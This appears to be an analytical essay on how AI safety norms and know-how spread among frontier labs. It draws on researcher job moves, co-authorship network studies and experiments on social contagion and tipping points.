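Safety researchers have debated this trade-off. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, alignment researcher Mark Xu argued that Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work, which could draw too many of them away from DeepMind. DeepMind has a lot of talent and computing power and might build the smartest models, so Xu thought it needed a strong safety department. Xu had heard, only second-hand, that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind.

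Commenters raised some good objections. Strong researchers may achieve more together, because they learn from one another and get better feedback. DeepMind is also larger and more bureaucratic, so ten extra safety researchers might change less there than at Anthropic. One thought that Anthropic could still become "the one actually good scaling lab" and that DeepMind was too far gone. Another thought most people overestimated the difference between the two labs.

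One commenter asked whether safety at a lab is more like an O-ring or like Swiss cheese. The failure of an O-ring, a type of seal, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a single weak part can ruin a lab's safety work, an extra researcher achieves little at a lab with many weak parts, so it makes sense for researchers to gather at the strongest lab. In the Swiss cheese model, every layer of protection has holes but covers some of the holes in the others, so an extra researcher probably does more good at the lab with the fewest layers. The Swiss cheese model seems closer to how norms spread, since one person who asks for a test can sometimes get it run. But that person needs a manager who will listen, and the commenters' main doubt about DeepMind was whether researchers there would have one.

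### What slows and shapes movement

California refuses to enforce almost all non-compete clauses, contract terms that keep departing staff from working for a rival, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign from one lab and start at another within days. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites earlier research that credits this policy with increasing job changes in the state's information technology sector and helping Silicon Valley to form.

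British courts can enforce a non-compete clause if they consider it reasonable. In 2025, London-based DeepMind was reportedly holding some researchers to clauses of six to 12 months while paying their normal salaries. Notice periods can delay a move further. British contracts for senior staff often require several months' notice, during which an employer may put the person on "garden leave", on full pay but away from work.

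Such delays probably hold back technical know-how more than norms. After a year away, a researcher's knowledge of how their former lab trains its models may be badly out of date, but their belief that a lab should test a model before release doesn't become outdated. During the delay, though, the researcher is absent from both labs, either of which might be deciding how to handle a new model.

Confidentiality duties continue after a researcher changes labs, in both California and Britain. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. A researcher can tell new colleagues that a certain kind of test is worth running, but often can't describe the unpublished result that made the old lab take the test seriously, so the new lab may adopt the test without hearing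 the best argument for it.

People who share information while still employed take a greater risk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust", while the three accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Colleagues who saw this happen will probably be more careful about discussing safety problems with friends elsewhere, so changing jobs may be one of the few safe ways to pass on what they have learned.

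Pay can weaken sorting by belief, because a large enough offer attracts people regardless of their views on safety. Some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year in 2025, and the company reportedly offered bonuses of over $2 million, plus extra equity of $20 million or more, to keep people from leaving for cofounder Ilya Sutskever's start-up. Wang and colleagues mention reports of offers from Meta of $200 million to $500 million. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has expressed concern about recruits who come to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

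That concern is easier to understand given how fast Anthropic is growing. At 152% a year, at least three in five of its researchers and engineers at the end of a year would have joined during it. At DeepMind's rate of 27%, the share would be about one in five, or somewhat more counting replacements for people who left. A fast-growing lab can get many newcomers to adopt its norms, but only while the people who already hold those norms remain influential enough to teach them.

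### Does know-how move more easily than norms?

There is reasonable evidence that technical know-how moves with people. Wang and colleagues used over 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace which firms 3,502 public companies hired their AI workers from. For each company, they calculated the average share of AI workers at those firms. Companies that hired from more AI-intensive firms had higher sales, even after the study accounted for their materials, capital and labour.

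Doubling the measure goes with only about 0.35% more sales, although the paper puts this at two to three times the effect of ordinary IT hires, relative to the number of workers involved. The link might exist because better-run companies hire from better places. The effect stayed positive when Wang and colleagues addressed this by using differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect hiring but shouldn't otherwise affect a company's sales.

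They also found that the benefit came mainly from hires out of "flatter" firms and firms that experimented more. The finding about flatness is less convincing than it sounds, because the study measures flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of levels in the hierarchy, with a maximum of 12 levels. A company with 120,000 staff on 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 staff on five levels scores 10. The measure therefore mostly tracks size, and the finding might just mean that hires from large companies are more useful.

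Li and colleagues' results point in a similar direction but are harder to interpret. Firms whose position in the AI mobility network improved sharply were worth about 10% more afterwards than similar firms whose position didn't. New staff may have brought valuable knowledge, but the firms' good prospects could equally have attracted both researchers and investors.

None of this shows that safety norms move in the same way, and there are reasons to expect them to move less easily. A new employer wants a faster training method and may have hired someone to get it, while a safety test takes time and may delay a launch. One person who knows the method can also put it to use, but a norm depends on colleagues who would object if people ignored it.

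A better study would check whether labs that hired from a lab with a specific safety practice adopted that practice sooner than labs that hired similar people from elsewhere. Even then, a lab might hire an expert because it had already decided to adopt the practice. OpenAI's recruitment of Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic is hard to interpret for this reason. OpenAI had had a preparedness team since 2023 and had advertised for someone to lead it, so it was already assessing catastrophic risks before Scandinaro arrived.

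A new safety hire's impact also depends on decisions by the company's leaders. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging safety with research under a new vice president. The merger could bring safety staff closer to the people who train the models, or put them under a boss who is mainly responsible for research results.

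## Who writes AI safety papers with whom?

Researchers at different labs can also learn from one another without changing jobs. Co-authorship is the easiest such contact to trace because papers list their authors. In a co-authorship map of the best-known AI safety papers, nearly all the researchers are connected. A map of conference papers suggests that the field is split between safety and ethics. In both maps, a small minority of researchers account for most of the links.

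### The authors of the best-known papers

Social science PhD students at Columbia University hand-picked 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They started with landmark papers, looked for more on social media, on forums where safety researchers post and in prominent researchers' publications, and checked their selection against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

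In the students' coauthorship network, each tie from a paper with *n* authors has a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), so a tie has a weight of 1 on a two-author paper and 0.1 on a paper with 101 authors. The students named this method after the physicist Mark Newman, but his original version, in *Who is the best connected scientist?* (2000), divides by *n* − 1 without the square root. That version assumes that scientists split their time equally among their coauthors, so every paper adds 1 to each author's total. With the square root, the 101-author paper adds 10 to each author's total, so papers with long author lists still weigh heavily in the students' network.

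Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected component, meaning that a chain of coauthors links any two of them. This is less surprising given that the average paper has at least nine authors, all tied to one another. The students' way of collecting papers also favoured a connected network, since a paper they found by searching a prominent researcher's publications would often share an author with one they already had.

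Academics and company researchers form separate clusters, and the people who link them have often worked in both. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by brokerage, a measure of how much someone connects otherwise unconnected researchers. Most had changed sector mid-career rather than straight after graduate school.

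These percentages can't both be right if a quarter of the 1,815 authors were above the 75th percentile. That would be about 454 authors, and 60% of them, or 272, would have had several affiliations, but at most 181 authors did. Most authors probably tied for last place with a score of zero, which would leave far fewer than a quarter above the threshold. If 60% of those above it had several affiliations, they numbered at most about 300, so at least five in six authors were probably not brokers at all.

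The comparison probably also exaggerates how much a second affiliation matters. Someone with only one paper in the collection is tied only to that paper's coauthors, who are already tied to one another, so no shortest path between other people runs through them. An author who lists different affiliations on different papers has at least two papers, and the second paper alone could make anyone a broker. A fairer test would compare people who changed sector with people who wrote as many papers but stayed in one sector.

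Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers of the 200, but elite universities ranked far above them in centrality, which is high for institutions with strong ties to other high-scoring institutions. The students concluded that the labs' research was relatively insular. A paper with *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another adds ln(1 + *ab*) to the tie between them, so ten authors split evenly add 3.3, and ten split nine to one add 2.3.

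DeepMind looks less insular in conference papers. Of 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, a language model classed 2,328 as AI safety research. DeepMind researchers helped write 107 of these, but DeepMind apparently led only 42, so its researchers must often have joined projects that other organisations ran. A lab can have many outside coauthors and still rank low in centrality if those coauthors work at less well-connected places.

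When the students published their first results, one reader objected that 200 papers were too few. Fellowship programmes pair newcomers with established mentors, and one of them, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. The reader thought that including all such programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500, and that the programmes might explain why universities looked so central. The students agreed that this was possible, since a fellow may list the university where she is studying even if her mentor works at a company. They promised to check how often that happened.

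Another reader suggested repeating the analysis on a larger, less selective collection of papers. The students planned to do so eventually, but worried that choosing papers by keyword would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. Anna Thieser, one of the students, said they had not used citations, which would have covered far more papers, because citations are harder to interpret than joint papers. She also wanted to add a comparison with another field. The lack of one seems the more important gap, because without it nobody can tell whether AI safety depends on career movers more than other research does.

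The project's later paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), still uses a "purposive" collection, one the researchers chose by judgement. Its abstract repeats that people with "hybrid credentials" connect universities and companies, but gives no new network figures. The objection about sample size therefore still applies.

### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a much broader sample in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers that were not really about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. "Safety" here includes robustness, misuse and loss of control, while "ethics" includes bias, privacy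 and surveillance.

Each paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that come from the safety list. About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and the rest both. An author's score combines the scores of all their papers. The author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

In this network, 83.1% of ties joined two safety authors or two ethics authors, a measure known as homophily. If the same authors had paired up without regard to field, about 51% of ties would have stayed inside a field. Of the ties that involved a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the fields counts against each field but only once in the total.

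Roytburg and Miller can't be quite right to describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. If an exclusive safety author and an exclusive ethics author wrote a paper together, it would count towards both their scores, and at least one of them would no longer be exclusive. Ties between the two groups would therefore be impossible, and homophily would be 100%. But 51% of the authors in the network had mixed records. The three percentages fit together exactly if the study assigned each of these authors to one side.

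The scoring also builds some homophily into the result. A joint paper pulls both authors' scores in the same direction, and it may be half the record of someone with only two papers. Two people could therefore look alike simply because they wrote together. Scoring each author only on papers written without the other would solve this. Until someone does that, 83.1% is best read as an upper estimate of how strongly researchers prefer their own field.

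The papers' contents are independent evidence of a divide between safety and ethics research. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to judge how far 3,536 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

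Some of this is ordinary specialisation, since a paper on noisy training data has little reason to discuss racial bias. The classification is also uncertain. When the two researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed only moderately with the model until they read its explanations and changed some of their own answers. But the two fields study several of the same problems, including opaque models and unreliable benchmarks, so one would expect more than 59 of the papers to try to combine their approaches.

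### How much depends on a few brokers?

The 1% of authors with the most coauthors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%. Well-connected people lie on many shortest paths in almost any network, so Roytburg and Miller compared these figures with two null models, artificial networks that keep some features of the real one and randomise the rest. They generated 1,000 versions of each.

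The first null model keeps every tie and shuffles the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. With random labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. The real figure is significantly higher, but about nine-tenths of it would remain without any divide between the fields. This suggests that the top 1% are not important mainly because they bridge the two fields.

The second null model keeps each author's number of ties but randomly changes who is tied to whom. If Ana has written with Ben, and Carla with Dev, the model might tie Ana to Dev and Carla to Ben instead. With ties swapped this way, the top 1% lay on only 38.3% of the paths. Researchers tend to write repeatedly with the same team, so few ties lead out of each team, and many paths run through the people with those outside ties. Random swaps create shortcuts around them. The two comparisons suggest the dependence on brokers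 comes mostly from how researchers form teams, and only slightly from the gap between safety and ethics.

Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors and measured the paths again. The table gives the percentage of paths between the fields that ran through the top authors.

| Authors removed | Top 1%, real network | Top 5%, real network | Top 5%, shuffled labels | Top 5%, rewired ties |
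|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 63.4 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 44.2 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 18.3 |

After 100 removals, the share of paths running through the top 1% of authors fell to zero, both in the study's network and in its two null models. This would be expected if the study kept tracking the original top 1%, who had all been removed by then and could no longer lie on any path. The top 5% still carried 81.8% of the paths, so the next-best-connected authors seem to have taken over as brokers. The study nevertheless treats the fall to zero as a sign of extreme fragility, as does the final version that Roytburg and Miller published in 2026.

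The change in homophily, the share of ties that stay within a field, is a better guide to the damage. Removing 100 authors, about 2% of the total, raised it from 83.1% to 85.8%. The share of ties between the fields fell from 16.9% to 14.2%, a drop of roughly a sixth. Cross-field collaboration therefore depends partly on a few people, but removing them does not come close to ending it.

Ethics research seems to be loosely connected in general, rather than simply cut off from a close-knit safety community. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, but the share was even lower for pairs of ethics authors, at 15.0%, compared with 23.6% for pairs of safety authors. Within seven steps, the difference between same-field and cross-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

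### Connected, but not robustly

The Columbia network shows that a field can be connected and still depend on a few people. Two researchers are in the same component if any path links them, so two large groups could be connected through one broker and lose all contact if that person left. News of a safety test could pass through the broker, but complex contagion, which requires exposure from several contacts, would be harder because each person would have at most one contact who knows the other group.

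Roytburg and Miller's results from removing the best-connected authors suggest that the real situation is less extreme, since other authors can replace them. Replacement may be harder between universities and frontier labs, because someone new who connects the two must have worked in both or have a lab's permission to publish with outsiders.

Neither study measures the ties that probably matter most for safety norms, which are those between safety staff at different labs and those between safety staff and the people who decide on releases. A researcher who connects safety and ethics may know nobody who trains frontier models, and one who connects a university with Anthropic may have no contact with OpenAI. The studies therefore can't show whether a norm could pass between labs.

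Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) analysed about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found that, in every major subfield, the share with both academic and industry authors was well below what random mixing would produce. If a fraction *p* of authors are academics and the rest work in industry, a paper with *k* random authors includes both kinds with probability 1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, with 80% academics and four authors, this is 59%.

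Random mixing is a very demanding standard, though, because people in almost any field write mostly with colleagues at their own workplace. About 26% of the 2025 preprints whose affiliations Maganur and Kejriwal could identify had authors from both sectors, so the sectors are not closed to each other. "Industry" here includes every kind of company, so the labs could be either more or less closed than this average.

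The close-knit safety community also accounts for a shrinking share of published safety research. Five of the nine safety papers at the three machine learning conferences in 2019 had a known link to a dedicated safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Nine papers are too few for a precise comparison, but most of the growth has clearly come from papers without a known link. A norm that spreads easily among the people who wrote the 200 best-known papers may therefore reach only a minority of those who now publish on safety. This may not matter much for frontier labs if the staff who run their tests still belong to the older community.

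### What a list of authors leaves out

Most scientific cooperation never leads to a joint paper. Laudel (2002), in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists about their collaborations and found that about half left no formal trace, while another third or so were mentioned only in the acknowledgements. That would leave roughly one collaboration in six visible in a coauthorship network. The proportion may be different in AI, where long author lists are common, but the lack of a joint paper is weak evidence that two people don't talk.

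Acknowledgements can show some of the ties that coauthorship misses. Danús, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact*, used acknowledgements in journal articles to map informal ties, and found that scholars outside this network had less impact. Informal ties also provided support that coauthorship did not capture. In AI safety, acknowledgements point to a central funder that a map of authors would leave out. The 2,328 conference papers credit Open Philanthropy 120 times, and the next most common philanthropic funder only ten times. A funder with that many grantees could spread or discourage a safety practice without writing any papers itself.

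Much of the contact between safety researchers is also social. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, nearly every safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier lab. Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed* describes a researcher who had been away from the Bay Area and wanted to catch up on the field by spending a few weeks at Constellation, a shared workspace, but in the end just asked people in its Slack channel. A coauthorship network would not show that exchange.

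Researchers who already work closely together may be less likely to write papers. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Many post on online forums instead, which are faster than conferences. Conference data therefore include little work on some of the topics that matter most to frontier labs. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, but only 55 were about testing for dangerous capabilities and nine about AI control, which aims to keep models from doing harm even if they try to.

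Company secrecy probably makes the maps understate the labs' connections. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. Two researchers at rival labs may discuss a safety problem over dinner but would struggle to get permission to write a joint paper about it. The labs' low centrality may therefore partly reflect limits on what their staff can publish rather than whom they know. The census study of AI researchers found that academics wrote far fewer papers after moving to a company, so a broker who joins a lab may become less visible in the maps while keeping their contacts.

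Coauthors may also have less in common than a shared paper suggests. On a paper with dozens of authors, some may never have spoken to one another. Even close coauthors may have worked together only on a research method, such as a way to find out which features of a text a model responds to. Their employers could have quite different rules about which tests a model must pass before release. If two people from different labs recommend a test in a paper, they have both endorsed it. But only the labs' own records of which tests they ran and when they delayed a launch could show that both labs follow the practice.

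## How do norms pass from one scientist to another?

A map of coauthors or job moves shows who could influence whom, but whether a safety norm passes between them also depends on the norm. A researcher can learn from one conversation that a safety test exists, but she may want to see several people she respects run it before she does.

### One contact or several

In simple contagion, contact with one person is enough to pass something on, as with a cold or a football score. Complex contagion requires contact with two or more adopters. Centola and Macy (2007) stress in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that these must be different people, so a colleague who recommends a test five times counts as one source.

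There are four reasons why people might wait for a second adopter before taking up a practice. The practice may have fewer drawbacks or achieve more when others do it too, it may seem more likely to work, it may look more respectable, and other people's enthusiasm may spread to them. At least the first three apply to safety tests. A lab that delays a launch to run a test loses less if its rivals also delay, its researchers may doubt that the test finds anything until others report results, and its managers are less likely to call the test eccentric once other labs run it.

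Suppose two teams of five work at different labs. Everyone talks to all their teammates, and people adopt a test once two of their contacts have. Two members of the first team start running the test. Each of their three teammates now knows two people who run it, so they adopt it too.

If one member of the first team is friends with Mia on the second, Mia knows only one adopter and doesn't adopt the norm. A second friendship between the teams still doesn't spread the norm through Mia's team. If it is also with Mia, she adopts, but her teammates know only one adopter, Mia, so they don't. If it is with her teammate Noor, Mia and Noor know one adopter each, and neither adopts.

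Three ties can convert the second team if two lead to Mia and one to Noor. Mia adopts first, then Noor, because she knows both Mia and someone on the first team. The other three know Mia and Noor, so they adopt too. But three ties to three different people would convert nobody. If the ties form at random once the first team has adopted, the chances of converting the second team are as follows.

| Ties between the teams | Chance that the whole second team adopts |
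|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

With simple contagion, a single tie would always have been enough. With complex contagion, the number of ties needed grows quickly as people become more cautious. If each person adopts the practice only after *a* contacts have, it takes at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties to carry it across, which is 3 for two contacts, 6 for three and 10 for four. Centola and Macy derive this for people arranged in a ring, but it also holds for the two teams.

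The example suggests that a norm may spread more easily when researchers move to the same team. One person who moves gives each new teammate one contact who runs the test. Two people who join the same team could persuade it to adopt the test, but if they join different teams, they may not persuade either one.

The usual way of finding influential people also may not work when people need several contacts before they adopt a norm. Measures of brokerage count shortest paths, which need only one tie at each step. Guilbeault and Centola (2021), in *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, found that measures based on such paths often pick out the wrong people in these cases.

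### Do people really need several contacts?

There is good evidence that a second contact adds to the influence of the first. In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) report a field experiment on a whole country's mobile phone users. They randomly exposed people to either one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. Two friends together had more influence than the sum of their separate effects.

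In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested whether close-knit networks spread behaviour better. The 1,528 participants had signed up for an online health community, and each had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". The behaviour studied was registering for a health forum. Whenever someone registered, that person's buddies received an email.

Centola ran six trials, each with a matched pair of networks. In the clustered network, a person's buddies tended to be buddies with one another. In the random network, each person had the same number of ties, but they were placed at random. On average, 53.77% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38.26% in the random ones, and the behaviour spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were more likely to register after two emails than after one, and slightly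 more likely again after three.

However, each trial started from a single person, so at least one other person must have registered after hearing from only one buddy. People's thresholds for adopting a behaviour therefore seem to be soft, rather than a strict requirement of two contacts.

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, proved that random long-distance ties speed up even complex contagion if people sometimes adopt after one contact. If adoption normally takes two contacts, the chance of adopting after one in a given round must exceed roughly one over the square root of the number of people. That is about 5% in a field of 400 and 1% in a field of 10,000, but these figures are only a rough guide because the proof concerns very large networks.

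A trade-off between reaching new people and reinforcing the message for those already reached probably explains the conflicting results. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) simulated networks with many combinations of the chance of adopting below the threshold and the chance of adopting above it. Even under the conditions that suited them best, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of the combinations, mainly those in which people almost never adopted below the threshold and almost always did above it.

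That 22% is a share of possible settings, so it doesn't measure how often real behaviours fall in this range. An expensive test that delays a launch might fall in it, since a lab is unlikely to adopt such a test just because one rival has. An easy practice, such as publishing a short summary of test results, probably doesn't. Clustering also helped less when adopters stayed influential for longer. A published safety framework can influence other labs for years, but other labs may never hear of a test that was run privately.

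Eckles and colleagues' result also depends on people mostly sticking with what they adopt. If people readily revert to their old behaviour, a lone adopter gives up before a second one appears, and long ties lose their advantage. Since labs can drop a test whenever a deadline approaches, support from a close-knit group may matter more for safety practices than for registering on a website.

All of these comparisons hold the number of ties per person fixed, so each tie to a distant stranger means one fewer tie nearby. This trade-off is weaker in a small field. Someone with 50 contacts knows 0.5% of a field of 10,000 people but 25% of a field of 200. In the smaller field, she can easily hear about a practice both early and from several people. This is probably the best argument from contagion models that talent concentration helps norms spread.

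### How large must a minority be?

A new safety norm often has to replace an old one, such as shipping as soon as the product works. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) studied how many committed people it takes to replace a convention. The study put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Each round, it paired people at random, showed both the same picture of a face, and paid them if they gave it the same name.

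Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

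Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their experiment, everyone in a group could meet everyone else, nobody had a reason to prefer one name, and the confederates never gave up. But a researcher who keeps demanding a test may lose a promotion, and her colleagues may have strong views about the delay it causes.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) made it expensive to deviate from the norm. They had 1,020 students in 54 groups choose between blue and green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but over time each player's preference switched to green. When two players chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and the fewer people had chosen a player's colour, the more that player paid.

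In their model, a group tips once the share of people who have switched passes 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*, where *b* is the gain from choosing the colour one prefers and *p* is the maximum penalty. If the gain is 40% of the penalty, the tipping point is 30%, and if the gain is 14%, the tipping point is 43%. All six groups with a tipping point of 30% changed to green, as did five of the six with a tipping point of 23%. None of the six groups with a tipping point of 43% changed, although by the end everyone in them would have been better off with green.

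Some groups chose their own penalties and set them so high that the average tipping point was 40%. Only one in six of these groups changed. This fits Abbink and colleagues' finding that peer punishment can sustain an inefficient norm.

With the tipping point still at 43%, three of six small groups changed, compared with none of the six groups of 20. This is weak evidence because there were so few groups, and the small groups also earned the least of any condition because their transitions took so long. When a poll let players state their preferred colour partway through, five of six groups changed. If researchers at several labs privately favour a test but each thinks the others don't, an anonymous survey might do more than another argument for the test.

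Group identity can prevent tipping. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues had all-Democrat or all-Republican groups play a similar coordination game around the 2020 US election. Once a group had a norm, the researchers paid some members to switch. With neutral symbols as labels, the change spread beyond the paid members and reached 69% of the maximum possible spillover. With pictures of a triumphant Trump or Biden as labels, the same payments produced no significant spillover.

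A safety practice might meet the same resistance if researchers associate it with a rival lab or a movement they dislike. Employees of the lab that invented it would probably adopt it faster, just as the partisan groups quickly settled on their own side's picture, but it would be harder to spread to everyone else.

### Influence among working scientists

Evidence from real laboratories is harder to interpret, because scientists who join colleagues with similar beliefs can appear to have been influenced by them. The same problem arises when researchers change labs. Much of the evidence concerns patenting, which is a useful comparison for safety norms because many academics once thought it conflicted with open science, then changed their practice within a generation.

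Stuart and Ding (2006), in *When Do Scientists Become Entrepreneurs?*, found that academic life scientists were more likely to found or advise a biotechnology company if their colleagues and coauthors had commercial ties. Bercovitz and Feldman (2008), in *Academic Entrepreneurs*, studied which of 1,780 faculty members in 15 matched departments at two medical schools reported inventions to their university. Faculty were more likely to do so if they had trained somewhere that encouraged it, if their department chair did it, and if colleagues of similar rank did it.

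When the department chair reported inventions, other members often filed only token reports, but they were more likely to take part in earnest when their peers did. Scientists whose training clashed with their department's habits tended to follow the department. A researcher who moves to a lab with weaker safety norms may therefore lose her own, and an order from the lab's leaders may lead staff to file test reports after little real testing.

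Data sharing shows a similar pattern. *To Share or Not to Share?* (Haas and Park, 2010) analysed 1,251 geneticists and other life scientists at 100 American universities. Whether they withheld information depended partly on what their peers did and on the attitudes of senior people in the profession. Haas and Park's explanation is that scientists may value the norm of sharing but look to others when they are unsure how it applies. The same seems likely in AI safety, where people can agree that a model needs testing but not know how much is enough.

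None of these three studies assigned colleagues at random, so some of the resemblance could come from like-minded people choosing to work together. Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, came closer to separating that effect from influence between colleagues. They found that postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine were matched with advisers mainly by scientific interests and location, so most did not choose an adviser for their attitude to patenting. Researchers whose advisers held patents were more likely to patent later, even after the study adjusted for the factors behind the match.

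That method may work less well for AI labs, since some researchers choose an employer because of its approach to safety. Better evidence would come from people who joined a lab for its computing power or pay and later changed their view of testing.

Small writing habits are easier to trace. Many scientists write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets them define shorthand commands called macros. In *Tracing the Use of Practices through Networks of Collaboration*, Rotabi, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Kleinberg (2017) followed macros through more than a million papers from 1991 to 2015. They kept only macros with at least 30 users and more than 20 characters, since people are unlikely to invent the same long macro independently.

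The study counted a macro as passed on when an author first used it in a paper with a coauthor who had used it before. For many macros, a chain of coauthors linked a large share of users to one early paper. Macros spread slowly. One for the brightness of the Sun took 20 years to travel six steps. The person who passed on a macro had usually written more papers than the person who received it.

A shared paper has only one source file, though, so the new "user" of a macro may never have typed it. The evidence is stronger when that person later passed the macro on to someone else. Adopting a macro also takes little effort and doesn't put a product launch at risk, so the spread of macros shows that habits can follow coauthorship ties, but not that a demanding norm would.

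Personal contact can matter even when written instructions exist. Rotabi and colleagues quote the historian David Kaiser, who found that most physicists who took up Feynman diagrams, a way to organise difficult calculations, did so after working closely with someone who already used them. This continued for years after instructions were published. Similarly, if a lab publishes a testing method, few other labs may use it until some of the publishing lab's staff help them.

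### When close ties spread mistakes

Faster spread is not always an advantage, because scientists can also spread a wrong conclusion. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who choose between a familiar method and a new one that might be slightly better. Each uses whichever method seems better so far, sees the results of the scientists she is connected to, and updates her beliefs.

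If all scientists see each other's results, a run of poor early results due to chance can lead the whole community to drop a new method that is actually better. Nobody then produces the data that would correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected communities took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method, because somebody was usually still trying it.

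Suppose an old safety test catches half of all dangerous models and a new one catches 60%. Five labs each try the new test on ten dangerous models and drop it if it catches fewer than half. Each lab has about a 17% chance of dropping it. If the labs keep their results to themselves, all five drop it only about once in 8,000 times. If they pool their 50 results and decide together, they all drop it about 6% of the time. Pooling makes each lab less likely to drop the better test, but makes it much more likely that all five do.

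*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that Zollman's effect is limited to hard problems, where the methods differ only slightly, the community is small or data are scarce. In easier cases, more communication does little harm and gets people to the answer sooner. AI safety testing seems similar to the hard cases, because there are few frontier labs and nobody can observe hundreds of catastrophes to learn which tests would have predicted them.

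Influential scientists can narrow a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the scientist's subfield than collaborators in comparable subfields did. Non-collaborators published about 8% more there, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

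Many of these newcomers came from outside the subfield and seem to have stayed away while the star was alive, even though few of the stars directly controlled grants or journals. Entry was also harder where the remaining scientists were close-knit. This evidence concerns how concentrated influence affects research topics, not how a concentration of people affects norms. Still, if a few prominent researchers define what a good safety test is, outsiders with a better test might not bother to propose it.

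A group can also keep a norm that hardly anyone believes in. *Modelling social norms* lists several mechanisms for this, including false enforcement, in which people punish others for breaking a rule they privately dislike. Someone who privately agrees with a colleague's request for more testing might still mock it because she assumes the rest of the team wants to ship, and the others might laugh for the same reason.

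### Cheap enforcement and its limits

People who know one another can punish rule-breakers without courts or contracts. In *Order without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied how ranchers in Shasta County, California, dealt with damage from stray cattle. The ranchers rarely turned to the law, which many of them misunderstood. They kept a rough mental account of favours and damage, gossiped about neighbours who behaved badly, and took stronger measures only if gossip failed.

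Ellickson argued that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that make their members better off overall. He called a group close-knit if information about behaviour circulates easily within it and informal power is spread widely enough for members to hold one another to account.

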